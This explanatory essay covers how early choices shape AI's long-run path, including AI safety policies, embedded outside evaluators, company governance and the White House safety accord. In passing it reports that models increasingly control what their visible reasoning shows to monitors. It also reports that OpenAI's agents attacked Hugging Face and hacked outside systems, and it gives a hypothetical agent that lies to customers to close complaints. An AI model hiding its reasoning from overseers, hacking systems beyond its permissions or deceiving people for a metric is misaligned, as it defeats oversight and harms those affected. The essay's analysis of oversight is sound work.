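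**Easy defence.** If attackers can almost never defeat defenders, whoever holds territory keeps it. MacAskill thinks this could plausibly be true of star systems, in which case the first groups to settle space might own most of it permanently. He thinks settlement could begin surprisingly soon after an intelligence explosion.

These mechanisms don't all have to exist at the start. MacAskill argues that a government able to keep power for 10 years could use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the chance of losing power is 10% in the first stage and halves at each later stage, the government has about an 81% chance of never losing power. If the chance stays at 10%, the government will eventually lose power, but it has a 35% chance of surviving the first ten stages, which cover more than 10,000 years.

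### Whether later choices erase early influence

Many people doubt that anything short of extinction has predictable effects over such long periods. Later generations make their own choices, and groups that adapt tend to defeat groups that refuse to. A society that locked in its beliefs in 2050 might be helpless against one that kept learning. The tools for locking in beliefs could also make change easier, since someone who can rewrite his convictions once can rewrite them again.

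In Forethought's essay, MacAskill accepts that history has been in constant flux but denies that this must continue. He compares history to a roulette wheel, on which the ball moves wildly and then settles in one slot. He also thinks people might choose preferences that resist change, such as wanting to obey a certain teacher and wanting to keep that desire.

The argument from competition is strong as long as there are competitors, but a world government wouldn't have any, and easy defence would protect a backward society from an advanced one. So MacAskill's case is strongest if power becomes concentrated or defence becomes very easy. If neither happens, his other mechanisms might preserve some people's values for a long time without preserving their influence.

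He also doubts that extinction has a special status. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If no such species evolved, he gives about even odds that aliens would settle this part of the universe. Preventing human extinction would then mostly affect who lives here, and might be worth, for example, 75% less than people assume.

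When these mechanisms arrive, they would preserve whatever values and institutions exist at that time, but they would not directly preserve a technical decision that an AI company makes in 2026. An early builder's influence therefore has to last until the mechanisms arrive, through ordinary path dependence and possibly across several generations of models.

### Three early choices in AI

AI companies have begun to write down what character their models should have, as Anthropic does in its constitution for Claude and OpenAI does in its Model Spec. These documents could matter enormously, particularly if AIs with these characters one day advise governments, enforce laws or help to design their successors.

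A company's early choices about how its model should behave may not last, because the company can rewrite the document that sets them out whenever it likes. They are more likely to last if something else comes to depend on them. Users might object when a familiar character changes, for example, or later models might learn from what earlier ones wrote. Legislators could also turn parts of the document into law. Some of these choices probably depended more than others on who made them. Almost any company would tell its model not to help with bomb-making, but another company, or a different group of writers, could easily have decided differently on whether the model should ever disobey its developer.

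Once thousands of people have downloaded a model's weights, nobody can get them all back. But models soon become outdated, so the release matters less over time. One developer's decision also often makes little difference to whether such a model becomes available, because if it keeps its model private, another may well release something similar within months.

An important exception is a model that allows people to do permanent harm. If the first downloadable model that makes it easy to create a dangerous virus is released six months before a rival plans to release a similar one, people may die in those six months, and defenders lose time they could have used to prepare vaccines.

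The custom of releasing weights may depend more on early choices than any single release does. Businesses build products on models they can run themselves, and engineers learn to adapt those models, so a government that wanted to restrict them would face more opposition each year. The first few years of the custom therefore matter more than the models released during that time.

The third choice is to have models reason in writing. Many AI models work through a problem in ordinary language before they answer, and people or other AIs can check this text for signs of deception or a plan to cause harm. Developers adopted this method mainly because it improved the answers, but it also turned out to be very useful for safety.

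Models' visible reasoning may not remain useful for monitoring them. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. The reasoning text is therefore becoming less informative, although the institute says that other methods can't yet fully replace it.

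Visible reasoning seems easier to abandon than the QWERTY keyboard, which lasted because typists would have had to retrain. Most people who use an AI model only want the answer, so they lose nothing directly if it stops writing out its reasoning. A developer might even save money, because a model that writes less uses less computing power. In terms of Arthur's model, there is a steady drift towards the alternative and no strong network effect to counter it.

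Developers and regulators could try to make readable reasoning hard to abandon. If insurers, outside evaluators and the law all required it, a developer that abandoned it would lose customers. These requirements would have to be in place before unreadable reasoning became much cheaper. Requiring a model to print its reasoning wouldn't be enough, because it could print reasoning that had little to do with its answer.

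Because there are only a few leading AI companies, they could agree to change a bad standard fairly quickly, as the southern railways did. They could also abandon a good one just as quickly if it became expensive for all of them.

### Foreseeing where a choice leads

Even if the outcome depends heavily on early events, an early builder may not know which choice will turn out better. Sholes was trying to stop his type bars from jamming, and Stephenson kept a track width he was used to. Both greatly influenced later technology without intending to.

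Arthur's model allows a rough calculation. Suppose an early builder can give either of two designs a start of 10 users, which raises its chance of winning from 50% to 75%. One design is better for the world, and the builder identifies it correctly with probability *q*. If it picks the wrong one, it lowers the better design's chance by 25 points instead. On average, it changes the better design's chance by

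**25 × (2q − 1) percentage points**

| Chance of picking the better design | Average change in its chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 points |
| 60% | +5 points |
| 80% | +15 points |
| 100% | +25 points |

A builder that is only guessing has a large effect on history but, on average, does no good. The value of entry should be calculated using this average effect as the change in the probability of a better path. An early builder who uses the full 25 points is assuming perfect foresight.

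The objection from Liebowitz and Margolis makes the careful builder's position harder still. The careful builder isn't needed when the better design is obvious, because somebody will usually find a way to profit from it, and can't help when nobody can tell which design is better. It can make a difference only when it knows something its rivals don't or cares about a harm they can ignore. A safety-minded AI company could plausibly be in the second situation, since its rivals' customers don't pay for most of the damage a catastrophe would do.

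People have had some success at foreseeing the effects of institutions. MacAskill thinks the American founders may turn out to have deliberately influenced the very long run. They wrote liberal values into a constitution that has lasted, in modified form, for over two centuries. If the United States is the first to build superintelligence and the institutions that follow reflect those values, the founders will have steered the future in a direction they would have liked. But this depends on a race to build superintelligence, which nobody in 1787 could have imagined.

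A builder that doesn't know which design is best can still try to prevent everyone from settling on one too early. Arthur suggests that a public authority could pay for work on promising technologies that have fallen behind, much as Cowan's planner would pay for more experiments. An AI company could do a little of this itself by developing several methods of monitoring its models while it can still monitor them through their visible reasoning. This would cost money and slow the company down, and the company would have to start before it knew which methods it would need.

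## Whether a first builder's safety practices spread

An early builder's choices can also last because rivals copy them. Amodei has said this is a large part of why Anthropic was founded, and he calls the process a *race to the top*.

A responsible practice starts to spread when one company adopts it and some recruits and customers prefer that company because of it. Rivals notice they are losing recruits and sales, so they adopt the practice too. Legislators may then require it of everybody, which is easier once several companies have shown that it can be done.

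Amodei writes that many of the people Anthropic has hired joined because of some particular practice, and that he asks each of them to mention it to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

He denies that the race to the top means hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. A company that is behind can take part, but he thinks the leader has more influence. He also admits that leading has a drawback, because it speeds up the whole field.

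In the earlier example, a 20% risk of catastrophe falls by a tenth of its value each year, so each month by which the leader speeds up the field adds about 0.18 percentage points of risk. To offset one month, the practices that rivals copy have to cut the risk from 20% to about 19.8%, which sounds achievable. To offset a year, they have to cut it to 18%.

### Written safety policies

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy listed dangerous capabilities to test for and described the safeguards that a model with those capabilities would need. Anthropic promised to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Rivals and governments followed over the next two years.

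| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its policy |
| October 2023 | Leading AI companies describe their safety policies at the British government's request |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes a first version of its Preparedness Framework |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework; days later, 16 companies promise at a summit in Seoul to publish policies of this kind |
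| February 2025 | Meta, Microsoft and Amazon publish theirs, and Elon Musk's company xAI publishes a draft |
| July 2025 | The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies that sign it to have such a policy |
| September 2025 | California passes a law that requires the largest developers to publish one |

The order fits Amodei's account, but it also fits other explanations. ARC Evals, which later became METR, helped Anthropic with its policy and was promoting such policies across the industry. If Anthropic had refused, ARC Evals might have found another company to go first. OpenAI had also promised the White House in July 2023, two months before Anthropic published its policy, that it would test its models for dangerous capabilities before release.

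Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published their safety policies in the same few days of February 2025. They had gone about seventeen months without copying Anthropic, then met the deadline they had accepted in Seoul, a summit in Paris that month. So the public promise probably prompted them, rather than the loss of recruits. Anthropic may still have helped indirectly, since the governments in Seoul could point to three working examples when they asked for more.

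Some of the new policies contained little. xAI's draft, for example, covered only unspecified future models. The company said it would finish a revised version within three months, but it took six. Several companies that made the promise in Seoul had published nothing by the deadline.

### How the policies weakened

In October 2024 Anthropic added a clause that allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer had already built something comparably dangerous without them. It reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. This is the argument that somebody else will build it anyway, applied to a single safeguard. OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025, and at the same time stopped tracking its models' ability to persuade as one of the main dangers in its framework.

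In May 2025, about a week before releasing a model that needed stronger security, Anthropic narrowed its commitment to protect that model from theft. The commitment no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as an employee who had access to the company's systems and knew how to misuse it.

The largest retreat came in February 2026, when Anthropic weakened its promise to pause, on the grounds that rivals might carry on. This counts somewhat against the idea of a race to the top, because Anthropic had made the promise nearly two and a half years earlier. If rivals had matched it in a form that Anthropic could rely on, the risk of their carrying on during a pause would have mostly gone away.

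The practice of publishing a safety policy has lasted much better than the promises in those policies. California's law requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but lets them choose most of its contents. A company can therefore legally weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and explains the change.

Companies now put their rules in writing, which is still useful because it is how outsiders know about the clause on rivals and the missing insiders. But the pause, the most expensive part of Anthropic's policy, has spread least.

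### Evaluators inside the companies

The second case is *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside an AI company with access to its internal systems and report on how safely it operates. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to having them. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators station in banks.

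Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing a finished model isn't enough. The behaviour behind the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, so testing the final version could not have caught it. A model might also do serious harm inside the company long before its release, for example by tampering with its successor.

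*Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported Anthropic's commitment on 12 September. Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as partners.

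Both chief executives had promised "employee-like" access, but the agreements differ greatly. The table compares Anthropic's agreement with METR and two of OpenAI's agreements. It draws on Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

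| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Team | Six people | Six people | Staff whom OpenAI approves |
| Access | Employee-like, with company equipment and internal tools | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | A handful of models, plus selected safety tests and records |
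| What the company can keep out of reports | Sensitive information, but it has no veto on publication | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and every result about models used only inside OpenAI |
| What evaluators can disclose about these limits | Whether their findings depended on removed material | How removals affect their conclusions | Which requests OpenAI refused, and how its restrictions affected their conclusions |

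Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It takes no payment from OpenAI, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its full findings. The public will learn nothing from Transluce about the unreleased models, the ones embedded evaluators are supposed to reach.

METR has a better arrangement at OpenAI. It will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and can set its own priorities there. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Goodfire's arrangement looks a lot like contract work to Mowshowitz.

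Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research must include OpenAI in any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved beforehand. It also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. These restrictions are serious because staff often know what an outsider has missed. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

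Anthropic also fell short of what its chief executive had promised. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", but Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) found that both companies then sought significant control over publication because they feared for their trade secrets. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that they did so until at least 5 October. Anthropic still reviews and approves reports from firms it hasn't worked with before. It pays one of these firms, Accenture, to evaluate it, though Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better.

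METR's first results from Anthropic show what this kind of access can achieve. Despite Anthropic's heavy redactions, METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and say what kinds of evidence were missing. It also publicly disagreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

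*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has too few people, Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time, and METR discloses that some of its staff have close friends at AI companies. An accountant with such ties would probably have to give up the audit. The comparison with bank supervisors is also too generous, since a bank can't make its supervisors leave. METR's public disagreement suggests that it is willing to contradict Anthropic, but it can't make the company change anything.

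### Why OpenAI followed

OpenAI had strong reasons of its own to let outsiders in, since its agents had carried out the Hugging Face attack. NPR places Altman's promise after both the attack and Anthropic's announcement, and OpenAI might well have invited outside investigators even if Anthropic had done nothing. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training after the recent incidents. When two companies react to the same events, the first to react can appear to have influenced the second even if it didn't.

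Fears among employees and others also led OpenAI to rethink a range of safety strategies, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. The prospect of regulation was another factor. In the White House accord, AI companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented its November agreements as a way of keeping that pledge and did not mention Altman's stronger one.

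Outside testing had also been growing for years. OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. It reported in a Future of Life Institute survey (2025) that it had given METR, Apollo Research and others early versions of its model o3. Testers didn't always have much time. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported METR's complaint that OpenAI had rushed the work.

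By early 2026 the access was much deeper. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several companies shared their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and private information about how they used and monitored AI. The report also drew on a recent exercise in which embedded testers tried to defeat a company's safeguards. In July, after the first misalignment incidents, METR set out what access outside investigators would need. Evaluators were therefore asking for something close to embedding before Anthropic offered it.

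Anthropic's commitment probably explains the timing and wording of Altman's promise, which came on the same day and used almost the same phrase, but it explains much less of what OpenAI signed in November. If the incidents and the accord would have led OpenAI to make similar agreements six months later, and such agreements last ten years, Anthropic's example accounts for six months of the ten years, a contingency of 5% on MacAskill's measure. Those six months might still be important, given how fast the models are improving.

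### What would show that the first mover caused it

If a rival adopts an arbitrary detail of Anthropic's safety practices, such as a waiting period of exactly 14 days, it has probably copied it. If it adopts only the sensible core, it may have worked that out for itself or heard it from the same advisers. Scholars use similar reasoning to tell whether one scribe copied another's manuscript. They look for shared mistakes, because two scribes are unlikely to invent the same wrong word.

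By this test, "employee-like access" looks copied, but the written policies look less so. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both linked dangerous capabilities to safeguards, but ARC Evals had recommended that to everyone, and neither company adopted Anthropic's numbered safety levels, which Anthropic had modelled on laboratory biosafety levels.

Comparing rivals would also help test whether safety practices spread through recruiting. If they do, companies that compete with Anthropic for the same researchers should copy its practices sooner and more faithfully than companies that rarely do. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did publish their policies well before Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, but they were also building the most capable models, so they had more reason to write one regardless of recruiting.

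Records of how rivals reached their decisions would be even better evidence. Emails from OpenAI's founders became public through a court case, and similar documents might show whether executives discussed a lost recruit or an upcoming law. Anthropic could also list the practices its recruits mentioned, with dates, so that outsiders could check how many rivals adopted them. The present evidence is Amodei's recollection, which may be biased because people tend to remember the times when their plans worked.

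A practice that spread without a prior scandal or a coming law would be especially convincing evidence of a first builder's influence. Neither of the two cases qualifies, because governments were already pressing for safety policies in 2023 and the evaluators arrived during a public alarm.

It would also help to see what happens when Anthropic retreats. If its example holds other companies up, they should have become less strict after it weakened its promise to pause in February 2026. If they kept to their policies, something else is probably holding them there, such as California's law. (If they had made no comparable promise to begin with, Anthropic's example was not doing much in the first place.)

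### How quickly rivals copy products

Rivals also copy what a leading company sells. In February 2025 Anthropic released Claude Code, a program that writes and runs software from a programmer's command line. Its two main rivals took the following times to release their own versions, counting from the first release of each product.

| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Written safety policy (September 2023) | 3 months | 8 months |
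| Command-line coding agent (February 2025) | Under 2 months | 4 months |

This is only one product, and a company may take longer to write a policy than to adapt a program it may already have been building. As with the policies, the dates don't prove influence, because OpenAI and Google might have released coding agents without Anthropic's example. But anyone who credits Anthropic with its rivals' policies because of similar timing should also credit it with some of the competition in coding agents, which now help companies build the next models.

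Products also spread more easily than safety practices because customers can tell whether they work. A rival that copies only the name of a coding agent will soon lose its customers. Few recruits or customers can tell whether an evaluator has enough access, so a company may get most of the credit for a safety practice by adopting a weaker version of it. Publishing the terms of the evaluator's access makes this harder. Critics noticed the gap between Altman's promise and OpenAI's agreements within days, largely because Apollo Research and Transluce had insisted on the right to describe the limits they worked under.

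Cautious practices spread more slowly when they meant giving something up. Anthropic held back its first chatbot, and OpenAI still released ChatGPT. But hardly anyone outside Anthropic knew about the decision at the time, so it could not have attracted recruits or embarrassed a rival. Anthropic's six-week delay in training is far more visible, so it is a better test of whether this kind of caution spreads.

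### Mowshowitz's objection

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the recruiting effect is real and usually good. But he complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic races towards superintelligence so that it can lead the race to the top, and so induces its rivals to run both races too.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on how safe the "top" is. Amodei thinks careful work can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz says Amodei has to believe this, because nothing else would justify the strategy. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence, even if ordinary safeguards solve most of the problems with today's models. In his view, all the companies could reach those standards a little sooner and still be heading for disaster.

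The two men could agree on how safety practices spread and still disagree about whether Anthropic reduces risk by leading the field, because that also depends on how well the practices work. Suppose that leading the field speeds it up by two months, which adds about 0.36 percentage points to a 20% risk. If the copied practices cut the risk from 20% to 2%, the reduction far outweighs the added risk. If they cut it only to 19.8%, the reduction is just 0.2 points, and Anthropic has made things slightly worse.

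Mowshowitz also argues that a company can take part from second place or joint first, as Amodei concedes. The invented numbers below illustrate why this matters.

| Position | Risk removed by copied practices | Months the field speeds up | Risk added by speed | Net change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear leader | 0.3 points | 2 | 0.36 points | +0.06 points |
| Close second | 0.2 points | 0.5 | 0.09 points | −0.11 points |

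The second company has a third less influence than the first, but it does more good because it puts less pressure on the others. The result would reverse if recruits and legislators ignored every company but the leader. Nobody has measured the influence or the pressure. Still, a company that justifies being in front by its influence on others should be able to estimate how much of that influence it would lose by being second.

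Mowshowitz also suspects that recruits may sometimes exaggerate. Someone who wants a job at Anthropic has a reason to praise whatever Anthropic is known for, and may repeat that praise to the company they turned down. That company may then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits. This mistake is harmless if the practice is good, but the same process would spread a useless or harmful practice equally well.

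Amodei answers that Anthropic's record supports its strategy, since it has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that sometimes circumstances leave it little choice. Its sacrifices are evidence that it means what it says, but not that its rivals behave better as a result.

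### A history without safety-minded founders

Some critics go further and blame people who worried about AI for starting the race, because their warnings inspired the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. One reply describes an imagined history in which none of these companies exists. Its author concedes that it is a story and not evidence, but it is useful because it shows what the alternative might have been.

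In this "quiet" timeline, everything happens more slowly, but researchers still discover neural networks that recognise images, and translation engineers still invent the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Nobody talks about general intelligence. Big cloud companies sell language models as dull office software and leave safety to their customers.

Accidents happen, but nobody connects them to a larger danger. For example, a telephone company rewards its AI agent for closing complaints quickly, so the agent starts falsely telling customers that an engineer has visited and found no fault. The company apologises and adds a monitoring dashboard. Regulators write narrow rules after each failure, and engineers learn to keep agents within tight limits because breakdowns cost money.

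In this account of a world without the founders, the companies eventually notice that much larger models work much better. By then chips are cheap and plentiful, so the companies can scale up extremely fast. By 2027 their systems are nearly as advanced as those in the more alarming forecasts for our own world, but hardly anyone has studied how to keep such systems under control. On this account, the scale-up would have started later and happened more suddenly without the founders, and people would not have used the extra years to prepare.

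The sudden finish in the story depends on plenty of chips already being available, as in the overhang argument. But demand for AI stays low for years in this story, which should mean fewer chip factories. The supply exists because the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, licenses its technology to several other firms during the pandemic for unrelated reasons. Without this coincidence, companies would have had to wait for new factories, and people would have had more time to notice what was coming.

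The story also removes too much to isolate the founders' effect. In it, Hinton and Stuart Russell, a leading computer scientist who has warned about AI for years, never become worried, and Bostrom never hears the early warnings. That alone would probably explain why nobody in the story works on safety. A fairer test would remove only the companies and keep the worried academics. They might then have used the slower years to develop methods of control, though they would have had less to study without access to the largest models.

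The question is even narrower for Anthropic, because DeepMind and OpenAI already existed when it began in 2021, and both had founders who talked about the dangers of AI. The relevant alternative is a world where Anthropic's founders stayed at OpenAI or went to universities or government, and somebody else had to be the first to publish a safety policy and give METR access. In that world, ARC Evals would still have been looking for a company to try its idea, and OpenAI's agents might still have attacked Hugging Face.

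## Who sets the early direction

Founders shape a technology in its first years, but so do people who can withhold something the founders need, such as labour, money or chips. The table gives one case from AI for each group.

| Who | Means of influence | A case |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | They choose the first staff, rules and owners | DeepMind's founders sold it to Google in 2014 on the reported condition that nobody use its technology for military purposes |
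| Employees | They can leave, and are hard to replace | In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to quit, and he was back within five days |
| Investors | They attach conditions to their money | In 2025 SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, but could cut it to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of the year. It restructured in October |
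| Customers | They can complain or cancel | In August 2025 OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o. Users protested, and it restored the model for subscribers within days |
| Suppliers | They control scarce parts | In February 2025 OpenAI ran short of chips and could offer GPT-4.5 only to its highest-paying subscribers at first |
| Governments | They can forbid, license or buy | Italy's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023, until OpenAI gave users more control over their data |
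| Rivals | They can release something better or cheaper | After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Altman said OpenAI would bring some releases forward |

The shortage of chips and competition from DeepSeek mainly affected when OpenAI released its models, while Italy's regulator and users who missed GPT-4o changed what it offered.

Influence also varies widely within a group. OpenAI's staff could get their chief executive reinstated. But *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Seven hundred people threatening to leave together are harder to ignore than a few specialists raising a concern privately.

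Founders' terms can also wear away. In February 2025 Google, DeepMind's owner, dropped its own public promise not to build AI for weapons.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a problem for anyone trying to direct a technology, now called the *Collingridge dilemma*. While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they can't foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. Once the effects are plain, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was the car. In the 1900s, a British royal commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. By the time people understood what exhaust fumes did to the air, they had built cities around driving.

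In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei uses the dilemma to explain why Anthropic at first asked only for transparency laws. In 2023 and 2024 the company expected that AI might one day help people make biological weapons, but it didn't know what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. A law written then could have created pointless paperwork and missed the main risks.

The proposals of an earlier House task force on AI have since gone out of date before anyone used them. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that House Speaker Mike Johnson described them as "rendered obsolete", partly by advances in the technology.

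Amodei thinks the risks are now clear enough for binding rules, but the industry gained political influence while legislators waited for evidence. By the time a technology's harm becomes visible, more people usually stand to lose money if it is controlled. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that people who run or invest in AI companies made some of the biggest personal donations of 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee that backs President Trump. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million. Trump opposes federal legislation on AI safety, though nobody has shown that the donations are the reason.

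The dilemma also affects what builders can claim when they say they are steering a technology. In the earlier calculation, a builder's average effect on the better design's chance of winning was the largest shift the builder could produce, multiplied by (2*q* − 1), where *q* is the builder's chance of picking the better design. As a technology matures, the largest possible shift shrinks and *q* rises. The numbers below are invented.

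| Year | Largest possible shift | Chance of picking the better design | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 points | 52% | +1.6 points |
| 3 | 25 points | 70% | +10 points |
| 6 | 10 points | 90% | +8 points |
| 10 | 2 points | 99% | +2 points |

In this example the builder does the least good in the first year, when it has the most power. It would do better to keep its early decisions easy to reverse, as Collingridge advised, and to make sure it still has influence in the third year. A company at the frontier could take this as a reason to stay there, but a regulator can also act in the third year without first speeding up the field.

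AI is unusual because developers replace their models every few months, so a company can change how it trains the next one fairly easily. Data centres, customers' reliance on the product, and investors' expectations are harder to change.

Legal liability partly avoids the dilemma. Duball describes a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, in which the plaintiffs argue that the company can't excuse itself by saying the agents acted on their own. Courts rule after harm has happened, so legislators don't have to foresee it, and the prospect of paying damages gives companies a reason to look for dangers in advance. However, liability works badly for the worst dangers, because no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic and nobody would survive extinction to sue.

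### What Anthropic's founders control

Anthropic has protected its founders' plans from its investors more thoroughly than most companies. Fortune described the arrangement in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* in October 2026, after the company filed to sell shares to the public. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic's stock, elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders, through a company they own, hold one special share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else.

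Even if all the other shareholders voted together, they would lose 50.1% to 49.9%. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but this won't weaken the founders' control. That control ends only if fewer than three founders remain in the holding company for 90 days.

Shareholders of an ordinary public company who disliked a six-week delay to the next model could try to replace the directors, but Anthropic's shareholders can't. The trustees who choose most of its directors gain nothing directly when the share price rises. This arrangement should make it easier for the company to accept a loss for the sake of safety.

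But the structure protects the founders' decisions whether or not they are careful. If the founders changed their minds about safety, public shareholders who cared about it couldn't outvote them, though the board that the trust elects might resist. The trust's power has no end date but can be amended, so its value as a safeguard depends on how hard it is to amend.

Investors can also influence a company without voting, by refusing to give it more money. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion while warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Executives who have encouraged investors to expect that valuation will find it harder to act on those risks. Altman said OpenAI would delay its share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", which suggests he thinks public investors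 would make those decisions harder. At the same time, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

Voting rights don't protect a company from its government. Anthropic asked the Pentagon to promise not to use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger military systems.

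The government issued two designations against Anthropic under different laws, and the courts reached opposite results. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other, two to one. Because the designations are separate, the California ruling doesn't remove the one that was upheld. Anthropic requested a rehearing on 13 October, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

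According to the law firm, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The argument has some merit, since few people would want a missile manufacturer to be able to disable a country's missiles because it disapproved of a war. But Anthropic needs some influence over its models to correct their faults and enforce its rules on use. A military customer therefore has more reason to distrust a company that makes a convincing case that it can steer its AI.

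The effect of Anthropic's terms depends on its rivals. If another company supplies a similar model without those limits a month later, Anthropic will have avoided work it objects to but hardly changed what the military can do. The terms would matter much more if every leading developer insisted on them, because the government would then have to accept them, force the companies to drop them, or build a model itself.

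This case should be awkward for people who would rather trust governments than companies to direct AI, because the company wanted stricter limits and the government objected to them.

### Acting together

Individual employees, companies and governments all have limited control, so many have tried to act together. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to create tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

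About six weeks after the staff's letter, Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis backed him. That doesn't prove the letter persuaded them, because the summer's security incidents had alarmed everybody. The letter was a request to the government and lacked the threat to resign that had made OpenAI's employees so powerful in 2023.

The most prominent joint commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

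1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. It also makes sure that its models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
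4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this, receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The text creates no new legal requirements, though it leaves open that the measures could become law later. Duball adds that nobody announced a way to enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". According to The Straits Times, he was also considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools.

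Three of the four layers are inside the company, and none of them limits how fast it develops AI. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Basu thinks Sacks treated the matter as settled. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president also praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

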